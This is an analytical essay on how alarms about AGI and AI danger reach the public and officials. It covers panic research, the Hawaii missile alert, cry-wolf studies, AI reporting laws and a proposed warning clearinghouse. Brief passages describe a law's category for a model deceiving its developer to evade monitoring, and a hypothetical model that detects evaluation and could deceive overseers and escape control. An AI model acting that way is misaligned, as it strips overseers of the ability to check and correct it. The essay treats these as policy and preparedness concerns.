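Two governments can check a warning with each other privately, but the public often hears an AGI alarm at the same time as the officials who must respond to it. Research on disasters suggests that officials' common worry, that frightened people will do more damage than the danger itself, is mostly mistaken. However, even calm people can ignore a warning they should follow, or leave a town in numbers nobody planned for.

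### What counts as panic

Quarantelli (2001), in *The Sociology of Panic*, writes that "panic" commonly means either extreme and groundless fear or flight in which people abandon even the strongest social rules, as when parents leave young children behind to save themselves. Disaster researchers mostly study flight, because fear is a sensible response to a danger such as a fire.

Panic of this kind is rare. E. L. Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center, drew on nearly 700 field studies and said he could cite only a very few marginal cases. Clarke (2002), in *Panic*, quotes this remark and describes a 1977 fire at a Kentucky supper club that killed 165 people. Most guests at first filed calmly towards the exits. Some screamed and pushed once smoke poured in, but they did not attack one another to get out. More would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner. Clarke concedes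 that nobody has surveyed enough disasters to measure how rare panic is.

*Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993) lists the conditions under which people flee in panic. They face a sudden, direct threat to their lives in a confined space, believe they can still escape, and see nobody who can help them. People who think they are completely trapped, as in a sunken submarine, don't panic in this sense. A nightclub fire can meet all the conditions, but news that a company has built AGI meets almost none of them, because there is no particular place for people to flee from.

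Newspapers can create the impression of panic where there was very little. When a Swedish radio station broadcast a fictional report of a nuclear accident in the 1970s, other media were describing widespread panic within an hour. Researchers later surveyed the audience and found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the report, fewer than 1 per cent had acted on it, and none of the respondents had fled. Quarantelli makes a similar point about the 1938 American broadcast of a Martian invasion. Only about 12 per cent of listeners believed it at all, and the stories of mass flight came mainly from the press.

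### When officials fear the public

The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess use the term *elite panic* for the ways leaders overreact, often because they expect disorder from everyone else. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), they argue that elites can fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and it is hard to prove in any single case that an official acted from fear.

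However, the belief behind such overreactions is common. In a survey by the psychologist John Drury and colleagues, police officers, civilian safety professionals and stewards at sports events endorsed the idea that crowds fall into mass panic and disorder. Officials who believe this may withhold bad news. For example, a ministry might hide a test result showing that a model can break into hospital networks, and an employee might then leak it. The public would learn about the danger and the concealment at the same time, and would have good reason to doubt the ministry's later statements.

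### The Hawaii missile alert

Early on 13 January 2018, the midnight shift at Hawaii's emergency management agency practised its response to a missile attack. Its supervisor then decided to repeat the drill at the change of shift. The agency regularly gave its officers no notice of these drills, to make them more realistic, according to staff of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sets technical rules for public alerts. The day supervisor heard about the plan only minutes beforehand and thought the drill was for the midnight shift, so nobody was supervising the day shift when it began.

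According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), the record of a hearing held in April 2018, the officers heard a recording that contained the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill", a phrase from the text of a live alert. One officer thought the attack was real. His colleagues understood that it was an exercise, but the agency's procedures let him send an alert without a second person's approval. At 8.07 a.m. phones across the state displayed "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." Most television and radio stations relayed the message automatically within seconds, and neither broadcasters nor phone companies had any discretion to question it.

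The times below come from MPR News (2018) and from an FCC account that the Hawaii Free Press published.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.07 | The false alert goes out |
| 8.09 | The agency tells Governor David Ige that it is false |
| 8.20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter and Facebook |
| 8.24 | Ige shares the correction, having not known his Twitter password |
| 8.30 | The agency calls FEMA, the federal emergency agency that runs the alert platform |
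| 8.31 | An official starts creating a correction for phones and broadcasters |
| 8.45 | The correction goes out |

The FCC's *Preliminary Report* (2018) attributed the 38-minute delay in correcting the false alert largely to the agency's lack of preparation. The agency had finished its latest checklist for the drill eight days before the alert, without including a step for correcting a false one. Big Island Now reported that the agency sent the correction after getting FEMA's authorisation, but the call with FEMA caused little of the delay. The call was about which type of message to use, and everyone on it agreed after 45 seconds. By then, 23 of the 38 minutes had already passed.

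### What people in Hawaii did

A month later the head of the FCC's public safety bureau told Congress that the alert had caused "widespread panic". Her statement in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018) offers no evidence about how people behaved. The University of Georgia's *Don't panic* summarises a survey that reached the opposite conclusion. Most respondents did not take shelter at once, but looked for more information and watched what others were doing, which disaster researchers call *social milling*. Sixteen per cent said they had seen and shared a tweet in which Tulsi Gabbard, one of Hawaii's representatives in Congress, said the alert was a mistake.

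The survey in *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) used volunteers recruited through social media and email, so it probably overrepresented the people most likely to check Twitter. Some people did flee. Representative Colleen Hanabusa told the Senate hearing that sirens had sounded at Pearl Harbor and that workers had run or driven off the base. But leaving a naval base that an enemy might well target is hardly irrational, and I think the survey is a better guide to how people reacted than the word "panic". Still, the alert did some harm, as some respondents had symptoms of traumatic stress afterwards.

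Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, analysed 14,530 original tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction and the 38 minutes after it. In the early tweets, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was true and expressed fear. After the correction, they also blamed the authorities, said they no longer trusted them and complained of not having known how to take shelter. The researchers chose tweets by keyword, so some of the people tweeting may not have been in Hawaii.

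The complaint about shelter was fair, because the message told people to act immediately without saying where to go. If a missile had been on its way, milling would have used up minutes they needed to reach safety. Officials who expect panic may say less, even though people in this position need more detail.

Hawaii now requires two people to approve every test and every live alert. This rule would have stopped the false missile alert, because only one officer misunderstood the drill. The FCC also advised agencies to separate test software from live software, plan corrections in advance and send them over the same channels as the original alert. According to the Associated Press' *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice on Alert Drills* (2018), the FCC recommended keeping the phrase "this is not a drill" out of drills. The US military's Pacific Command found that its operations centre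 could not receive text messages, so the alert did not reach it directly. It arranged to get the state's alerts by email and added the state agency to its conference call on missile events so the two could check with each other.

### Leaving Three Mile Island

Most people in Hawaii seem to have done less than the alert told them to, but at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, people did far more than officials advised. A reactor there partly melted on Wednesday 28 March 1979. Clarke writes that the company running the station did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the accident was, because its representatives wanted to "ease the level of panic and concern". *Three Mile Island* (2004), a day-by-day history, heads its chapter on Thursday with the quotation "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" and titles its chapter on Friday "Going to Hell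 in a Handbasket".

On Friday morning a helicopter measured radiation of 1,200 millirems an hour directly above one of the plant's vents. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's headquarters had just calculated that a release could produce exactly that level on the ground outside the plant. As the presidential commission on the accident later explained, they took the match as confirmation and recommended an evacuation, although a reading taken above a vent was weak evidence of conditions on the ground. Governor Richard Thornburgh first asked people within ten miles to stay indoors. Around midday he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave.

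That advice covered roughly 3,400 people. A telephone survey by Cynthia Flynn for the regulator estimated that about 144,000 people within 15 miles of the plant left, or some 42 for every person the governor had advised to go. The children among the 3,400 needed adults to take them, but even if each of the 3,400 had left with three relatives, the whole group would have made up less than a tenth of those who left.

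In hindsight this was an over-response, because the accident exposed people nearby to very little radiation. It was not panic in the researchers' sense, because most families drove away in an orderly way, often to stay with relatives. They had heard in quick succession that the danger was over, that they should stay indoors and that some of their neighbours should go, and many told Flynn's interviewers that the information was confusing. The advice that only some people should leave was also hard to believe, because parents who heard that the area was unsafe for a four-year-old had no obvious reason to think it safe for a six-year-old.

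### Reading the markets

Share prices move within minutes of AI news and are recorded exactly, but they are easy to misread. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about 17 per cent of its value, or close to $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss of any company in US history. The usual explanation is that investors feared DeepSeek's cheap R1 model meant AI developers might need fewer chips. But DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, and much of what changed during that week was the amount of attention it received, which suggests that investors were also reacting to one another.

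The day after falling 17 per cent, Nvidia's shares rose by about 9 per cent, which brought them back to roughly 90 per cent of their starting value and recovered almost half of the loss. The fall reflected expected chip sales, not how dangerous R1 might be. An alarm about a more powerful model could instead push Nvidia's shares up if investors expected the model's developer to buy more chips.

Economists try to isolate the effect of a piece of news with an *event study*, which compares a share's movement with the movement they would have expected anyway:

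unexplained change = actual change − (usual sensitivity × change in the whole market)

Suppose a chipmaker's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market. On the day of an AGI alarm, they fall by 8 per cent while the market falls by 4. The market's fall accounts for 6 points of the drop, leaving 2 unexplained. If the unexplained part is often 3 points on days with no particular news, the alarm may have had no effect on the company. This method can miss an alarm that moves the whole market, because it subtracts the market's movement.

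It would also work poorly for the AGI claims of September 2026. OpenAI was a private company, so it had no public share price that could move in response to Greg Brockman's "AGI era" claim. Jensen Huang made his declaration on the Sunday of a holiday weekend, and American exchanges did not reopen until Tuesday. Any movement in Nvidia's shares that morning would have combined the effect of his post with that of everything else that had happened since Friday. A poll on whether AGI has arrived would measure what people believe, but they can answer yes without changing anything about their jobs or savings. It is better to ask people both what they believed and what they did, as the Swedish researchers did.

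### Bank runs and Mythos Preview

A bank run comes closer to the conditions for panic than a falling share price does, because depositors who withdraw first get their money and those who wait may not. A bank might owe $1,000 to each of 100 depositors and hold $20,000 in cash and $80,000 in loans, which would fetch only half their value in a hurried sale. If everyone asks for their money at once, the bank can raise only $60,000, so it pays the first 60 people in full and the other 40 get nothing. A depositor who hears that an AI model has broken into the bank may know that the rumour is false and still join the queue, because she expects others to believe it. Deposit insurance removes most of her reason to run, as Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed in 1983.

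Alarm about hacking therefore needs careful handling in finance. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview set off such an alarm in April 2026, and the American and Chinese governments responded in part by quietly discussing an emergency channel. Gary Marcus thought the panic was misplaced. Measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supported the officials on one point, indicating that AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks was growing faster than its earlier trend.

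Marcus and the institute could both be right. A model may be much better than its predecessors at breaking into test networks and still be unable to bring down a well-defended bank. Tests directly show only the first of these. Whether officials overreacted also depends on what they did. Opening a diplomatic channel has few downsides, and it would be useful even if Mythos Preview turned out to be less dangerous than they feared. Asking banks to repair weak software is sensible for similar reasons. But a regulator who publicly hinted that deposits were unsafe might cause the bank run he feared.

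### The first public message

An official rarely knows much when the first message has to go out. It should still say what is known, what is not known, what people should do and when they will hear more. If an AI agent had entered the computers of two hospitals, the message might read:

> An AI agent has entered computer systems at Northgate and Riverside hospitals. We do not yet know how it got in or whether it has reached other hospitals. Both emergency departments are open. If you have an appointment at either hospital today, phone before you travel. Nobody else needs to do anything. We will publish an update at 3 p.m., even if we have nothing new to report.

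Officials who admit what they don't know can more easily correct the message later without seeming to have lied. The company at Three Mile Island lost that advantage by playing down the accident. The instructions must be specific enough to follow, unlike those in the Hawaii alert, and should cover families as well as individuals. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes people waiting for relatives to assemble or collecting children from school before they act on a warning. The message includes a sentence for everyone else because roughly 140,000 people left the area around Three Mile Island without being advised to. That sentence should explain the boundary if it looks arbitrary, and officials should leave the sentence out if they don't know who is safe.

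People have less reason to search for news if they know what time the next update will come. Many will search anyway, so the hospitals, the ministry and the police should all publish the same facts. *Going Viral*, an article on messaging in public health emergencies, recommends preparing message templates in advance, because writing from scratch during a crisis takes time and makes mistakes more likely. The templates should include a correction that can be sent over every channel that carried the warning.

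The public can do nothing useful about most claims that AGI has arrived, so official statements about them would not include instructions. A government could say that it has seen the claim, that nobody has confirmed it, and that people need not change their plans. It could also give the date on which it will report its evaluators' findings. It should not say that there is no danger unless it has checked.

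## Whether false alarms weaken later warnings

A government that issues a false public warning will probably have to warn the same people again. According to the *cry-wolf hypothesis*, each false alarm makes people less likely to respond to the next alarm, even if the alarms are otherwise identical. The hypothesis is about behavior, so it would be wrong if people complained about a false alarm but took shelter just as readily at the next one.

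Responding less to warnings after false alarms is sometimes sensible. Villagers who learn that their lookout mistakes dogs for wolves should pay him less attention, although they may then ignore him when he sees a wolf. In their model of warning thresholds, Roulston and Smith assumed that false alarms weaken later responses. Researchers who have tried to measure this effect disagree about whether it exists and how large it is.

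### Experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the best-known early experiments in the 1970s. He told volunteers to expect something painful, such as an electric shock, then cancelled it and later threatened them again. They showed less fear the second time, which he called the false alarm effect. But people who feel less afraid may still take precautions.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested 354 participants who used temperature forecasts, and in some cases a computer's advice, to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Participants became less likely to follow the advice when the computer gave nine extra false alarms, bringing the total to 38 out of 56 recommendations to salt, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. The researchers described the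 effect as moderate. Reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly improve compliance, but telling participants the probability of freezing did.

In *Weathering Climate Change*, researchers played a game with farmers. Those who had experienced false alarms did worse in later rounds and were willing to pay less for a real forecasting service, which suggests that false alarms can do harm beyond a single decision.

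### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide the best evidence from outside the laboratory, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. Researchers call this share the *false-alarm ratio*. It differs from a test's false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They estimated that a tornado kills 12 to 29 per cent more people and injures 14 to 32 per cent more in an area whose false-alarm ratio is one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference. This is the most worrying result in the literature, but casualty records can't show whether the victims had stopped believing the warnings.

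Surveys can measure people's beliefs more directly. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their local warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about 17 real tornadoes or tornado warnings, within a month of each event. The response rate was only 11 per cent. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that if 60 in 100 households would normally act, a ratio 10 percentage points higher would reduce that to about 55.

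However, these people did not seem to know how common false alarms were. Almost 65 per cent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the official ratio was above 50 per cent in most of the areas. Their impressions also didn't predict whether they had acted. False alarms seem unlikely to discourage people who barely notice them. The counties may have differed in some other way that affected behaviour, and a sample of 17 events is too small to rule this out.

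Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no drop in response due to false alarms in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents thought on average that 39 per cent of local warnings were false, but the actual figure was 87 or 88 per cent. The actual rate did not predict whether they had acted on a past warning. People who *believed* that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who shelter for nothing are more likely to remember the false alarm.

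Lim and colleagues' margins of error suggest that a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher would reduce the odds of acting by at most about 6 per cent, whereas Trainor and colleagues estimated 18 per cent. Ratios were high in most of the counties Lim and colleagues studied, but too little variation probably doesn't explain why they found no effect of that size. They also allowed for differences between states, which Trainor and colleagues did not. However, their counties averaged fewer than 13 warnings in five years, so the recorded ratios were partly due to chance, and this kind of random error tends to hide real effects.

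The researchers also give different practical advice. Lim and colleagues think forecasters should issue the warning when in doubt. Kevin Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that he saw merit in reducing false alarms even though it meant missing more storms (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*). His own study with Sutter suggested that forecasters could not reduce casualties by trading one kind of error for the other.

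### What could reconcile the studies

The burden of responding may explain some of the disagreement. Sheltering from a tornado usually takes a few minutes, and people in the southeastern surveys reported relief and gratitude when none came. Salting roads when it isn't needed wastes money, so it gives people more reason to resent bad advice.

The reason for a false alarm probably matters too. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41 per cent described a reasonable prediction that did not come true, but 35 per cent described a warning issued without good cause, and some of them spoke of lies. Forecasters who warn about a visible storm can explain a false alarm more easily than Hawaii's emergency agency could explain its missile alert.

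People also fail to take shelter for reasons unrelated to past warnings. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (2022), Demuth, Vickery and colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on a single day. The survivors had followed the threat closely, but many had nowhere safe to go. Most of those killed were in two mobile-home parks without storm shelters. Because the study interviewed only survivors, it could not establish what those who died had thought of the warnings.

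I think false alarms probably weaken later responses, but only slightly when responding takes few resources and people can see why someone was worried. The laboratory results give more reason for concern when every response takes a lot of resources.

### Israel in 1973

In the spring of 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt might attack in May. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely, but David Elazar, the chief of staff, raised the army's readiness and called up some reservists. No attack came, and accounts commonly put the cost of the mobilisation at about $10 million.

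That autumn Egyptian and Syrian forces gathered near Israel's front lines, and Zeira again thought war was unlikely. Israel ordered a large mobilisation only on the morning of 6 October, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. On the cry-wolf reading, the false alarm in May had made Israeli leaders reluctant to pay for another and more inclined to trust Zeira, who had been right.

Historians dispute how much the May 1973 alert contributed to Israel's failure to anticipate the October war. Israeli intelligence already believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. That belief could explain the failure even without the alert. The alert also sped up the formation of new units, which helped Israel once the war began.

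The May alarm may not have been false. Some accounts say that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, planned an attack and postponed it, but he later claimed that he had staged the preparations to deceive Israel. If he was telling the truth, he created a false alarm on purpose, and an enemy can do this repeatedly until the other side tires of responding.

### What AI warnings actually predicted

Critics say that the public has already lost patience with AI safety advocates. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, said in December 2024 that people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". This criticism is fair only if the advocates predicted that those systems would end the world.

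In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. Headlines that called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release" made this claim sound much more dramatic. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People later used more capable models for fraud and covert propaganda.

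The two best-known open letters of 2023 contained no dated forecast. The March letter, which Musk signed, called for a pause. In May, researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Developers then built much stronger models without causing a catastrophe, though OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. This record is evidence against the view that the next model after GPT-4 would probably be disastrous, but only slight evidence against the view that the chance was 1 per cent. Neither letter stated how likely its signatories thought a disaster was.

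Compute thresholds are also easy to mistake for predictions. They trigger safety duties based on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed outside audits and strict security for models trained with at least 10²³ calculations. Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could already download, exceeded that level. The European Union later chose 10²⁵ for its stricter duties, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶.

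The lowest of these thresholds now looks badly chosen, because auditing a model that is already on thousands of private computers can't prevent much. The harmlessness of Llama 2 doesn't prove the threshold was wrong. By the rule for acting on an alarm, a $1 million audit that would prevent a $10 billion disaster is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 10,000. Even 1,000 harmless models would be weak evidence against a risk that small.

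Some people did give dates. In 2014 Musk wrote that there was a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. The ten years ended in 2024 without an AI disaster of the kind he seemed to mean. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people could arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proven wrong until 2043. Other advocates have refused to give dates, so their timing can't be checked.

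### Alexander's reply and its limits

Scott Alexander replies to the critics that past false alarms do not refute a risk that grows over time, which is also the point of his drug-dose comparison. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses this reply to defend SB 1047, California's 2024 safety bill, which would have required safety tests for models above a compute threshold. The essay gives the threshold as 10²⁵ operations when it was 10²⁶, but the argument doesn't depend on the figure.

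A failed AI warning is evidence about the person who gave it, but only weak evidence about the next model. If a pundit wrongly predicts that an elderly dictator will die this year, the pundit deserves less trust, but the dictator's chance of dying next year still depends on his age and health.

Alexander admits that he made this mistake himself, despite understanding the logic. In 2024 he dismissed concerns about President Biden's mental decline because similar claims in 2020 and 2022 had seemed wrong, even though he puts the chance that a man of that age develops dementia at about 4 per cent a year.

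Each side is partly right, as a simple example shows. Suppose AI will improve in ten steps, with a 5 per cent chance that serious danger first appears at each step and a 50 per cent chance that it never appears. After five safe steps, the chance that it will appear by the tenth has fallen from 50 to 33 per cent, so critics are right to find the record reassuring. But the chance that it will appear at the *next* step has risen from 5 to about 7 per cent, because five of the steps at which it might have appeared have been ruled out.

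Alexander's argument rests on the premise that AI must eventually become dangerous. He thinks it would be surprising if AI in 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. That is plausible, but defences may improve too, so it doesn't follow that a catastrophe must happen. Like Grace's defence of frequent warnings, his argument justifies repeated checks more easily than repeated shutdowns.

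A sound argument can't make people listen if they are tired of warnings. Advocates could help by giving a probability along with their advice, as the road-salting experiment suggests. In Bolton and Katok's *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, recommendations to act without a probability were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than probabilities were. Combining the two kept most of the benefits of each. Bolton and Katok found little evidence that explaining how the risk figures led to the recommendation could replace giving the figures.

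### Y2K and the prevention paradox

Successful action can make a true alarm look false. People often call this the *prevention paradox*, although epidemiologists use the term for something else. The usual example is the Y2K bug. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers spent more than a decade correcting them, and common estimates put the cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States and Russia put officers in the same room in Colorado so that neither country would mistake a computer fault for a missile attack.

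The Y2K bug was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that had not been properly corrected miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the warnings had been hysterical.

This doesn't show that all the spending was necessary. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea did much less and also had few serious failures. Those countries may have benefited from corrected software that companies elsewhere had paid for, and some relied less on old programs. Even so, the comparison suggests that some organisations could have repaired minor systems only after they failed.

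Anyone whose warning doesn't come true can claim that it prevented a disaster, so it is important to check what people did in response. The 2023 pause letter can't have prevented a catastrophe by stopping development, because the leading developers did not pause. OpenAI did withhold the full GPT-2 model, but two graduate students published a replica in August 2019, before OpenAI released the original. The delay therefore can't explain why there was so little misuse after the replica was published.

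AI developers can leave better evidence. Suppose evaluators find that a model breaks into a test network in 30 of 100 attempts, and the developer then adds a safeguard. The evaluators should repeat the test with and without the safeguard and publish both results. If the model still succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts without the safeguard but only 1 per cent with it, people who later see no attacks will have a reason to believe the original warning was right.

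## Who receives AI warnings and how they are assessed

An evaluator who finds that a model can break into hospital networks has to send the result to someone who can act on it. New laws in the United States and the European Union name an office to receive some of these warnings. The laws mostly cover harm that has already happened and risks that developers have assessed themselves. No public body has a duty to check a claim that AGI has arrived.

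### The reporting laws

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines frontier developers as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

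Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result
2. a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

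A catastrophic risk is a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Only the fourth kind of event can happen before anyone is harmed.

California's legislators had a broader aim, writing that reporting would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But a developer whose tests show for the first time that its model could help someone make a pathogen has no incident to report. If its annual revenue is above $500 million, it must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of the model. These summaries are normally due every three months, so a dangerous result could stay inside the company for most of a quarter.

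New York's RAISE Act, whose final version the governor signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote it, copies California's four kinds of incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report them. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley singles out this deadline as a marked departure from California's law. The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion.

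The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and the Commission restated this duty in draft guidance (European Commission, 2025). The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (European AI Office, 2025) sets deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

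The code is voluntary, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticizes it for leaving the criteria for reporting a serious incident unclear. The code covers risks as well as incidents. A company that signs must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time it releases the model, or soon afterwards if the office agrees. The company must update the report if a near miss undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable.

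| | California | New York (from 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Penalty for false statements about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Fines for misleading answers to formal requests |
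| Who can enforce the rules | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, through the courts | European Commission |

Both states ban developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban covers exaggeration as well as concealment, but not lies about a rival's model, and the penalties apply only to large developers. Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request.

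The Commission also has the strongest powers to investigate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, access models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 90 of the Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects a model poses a concrete risk at European level. This is the closest thing in these laws to an official alarm that someone other than the developer can raise before harm occurs.

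### No one to check a claim of AGI

Neither state law mentions AGI. Their reporting duties, like the EU's, depend on incidents and risks, so Greg Brockman gave no agency a reason to open a case when he welcomed the "AGI era". The only publicly known body responsible for verifying AGI itself was the private panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025.

Adding AGI to the list of reportable events would probably not help much, because a company could choose a definition as strict as Demis Hassabis's to avoid reporting, or a loose one to attract attention. A duty to report specific dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, would be harder to evade and more useful to recipients.

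Government testing institutes, mainly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, already look for such capabilities. Developers give them access voluntarily, and no law sets a deadline for reporting incidents to either. A general federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a US agency about something material, but a company breaks no rule by telling the US institute nothing. The institutes can examine models, while California's emergency office has a legal right to receive reports but no stated right to examine models.

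### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

A *clearinghouse* receives warnings from many sources, checks them and passes them to the people who must act. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) proposed one for the United States. It would collect evidence about what models can do, because incident reports arrive too late to prevent the first disaster.

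Suppose an independent researcher discovers that a new model can find serious flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants. The warning would pass through five steps:

1. **Report.** The researcher sends the evidence to a coordinating office. Companies that develop the most advanced models would have to report such results, while everyone else could do so voluntarily.
2. **Intake.** The office records the report in a standard form and keeps it confidential, so that attackers don't learn of the capability before the water companies do.
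3. **Triage.** Staff judge how severe and urgent the threat is and decide who needs to know. They could adapt the method that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, uses to rank software flaws.
4. **Working group.** An agency with expertise in the threat leads a group of officials, companies and outside specialists, who check that the capability is real and plan a response.
5. **Mitigation.** The developer might restrict access to the model while the water companies use it to find and repair their own flaws.

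If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the president and the National Security Council would take over coordinating the response.

Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At the upper end, each employee would handle about 67 reports a year, or one every three or four working days. Most reports would probably concern harmless models. Even triage that caught 90 per cent of the real dangers would miss some, so the office should keep the reports it sets aside, because a second report about the same capability might show that one of them needs another look.

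They preferred to put the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls and already received reports from AI companies under an executive order from President Biden. They also considered the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, partly because companies might speak more freely to an agency that doesn't regulate them. However, such an agency can't compel a company to share information.

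They warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. As a fallback, they proposed voluntary agreements or an independent coordinator at an organisation such as MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government. Competing companies that shared safety information through the coordinator might need protection from antitrust lawsuits.

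Capability reports are easier to get wrong than incident reports, because a test result can depend on the test harness or on leaked questions. A clearinghouse that only forwarded reports would spread those errors and make them look official. The fourth step is therefore essential, and the working group needs to run its own tests before it tells a ministry that the danger is real.

### Three emergencies on paper

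Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing the weights of a powerful model, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

The loss-of-control scenario begins with a company whose previous model made its AI research two to three times as fast. A new model seems to make it ten times as fast. Tests suggest that the model can tell when it is being evaluated and will soon be able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. The company uses it anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will get ahead. Some employees see a danger to national security but don't know whom in government to contact, or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials have heard of runaway AI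 progress but give it less priority than China and deliberate misuse.

This would be a missed alarm, because the evidence exists but never reaches anyone who can use it. The researchers wrote the employees' confusion into the scenario, so it can't show how real employees would behave. Outside the scenario, they found that the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover risks from AI and that nobody had clearly divided responsibility for an AI emergency among the agencies.

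Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with employees at AI companies, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and government auditors stationed inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also recommended an AI emergency unit, response plans with triggers chosen in advance, and regular drills.

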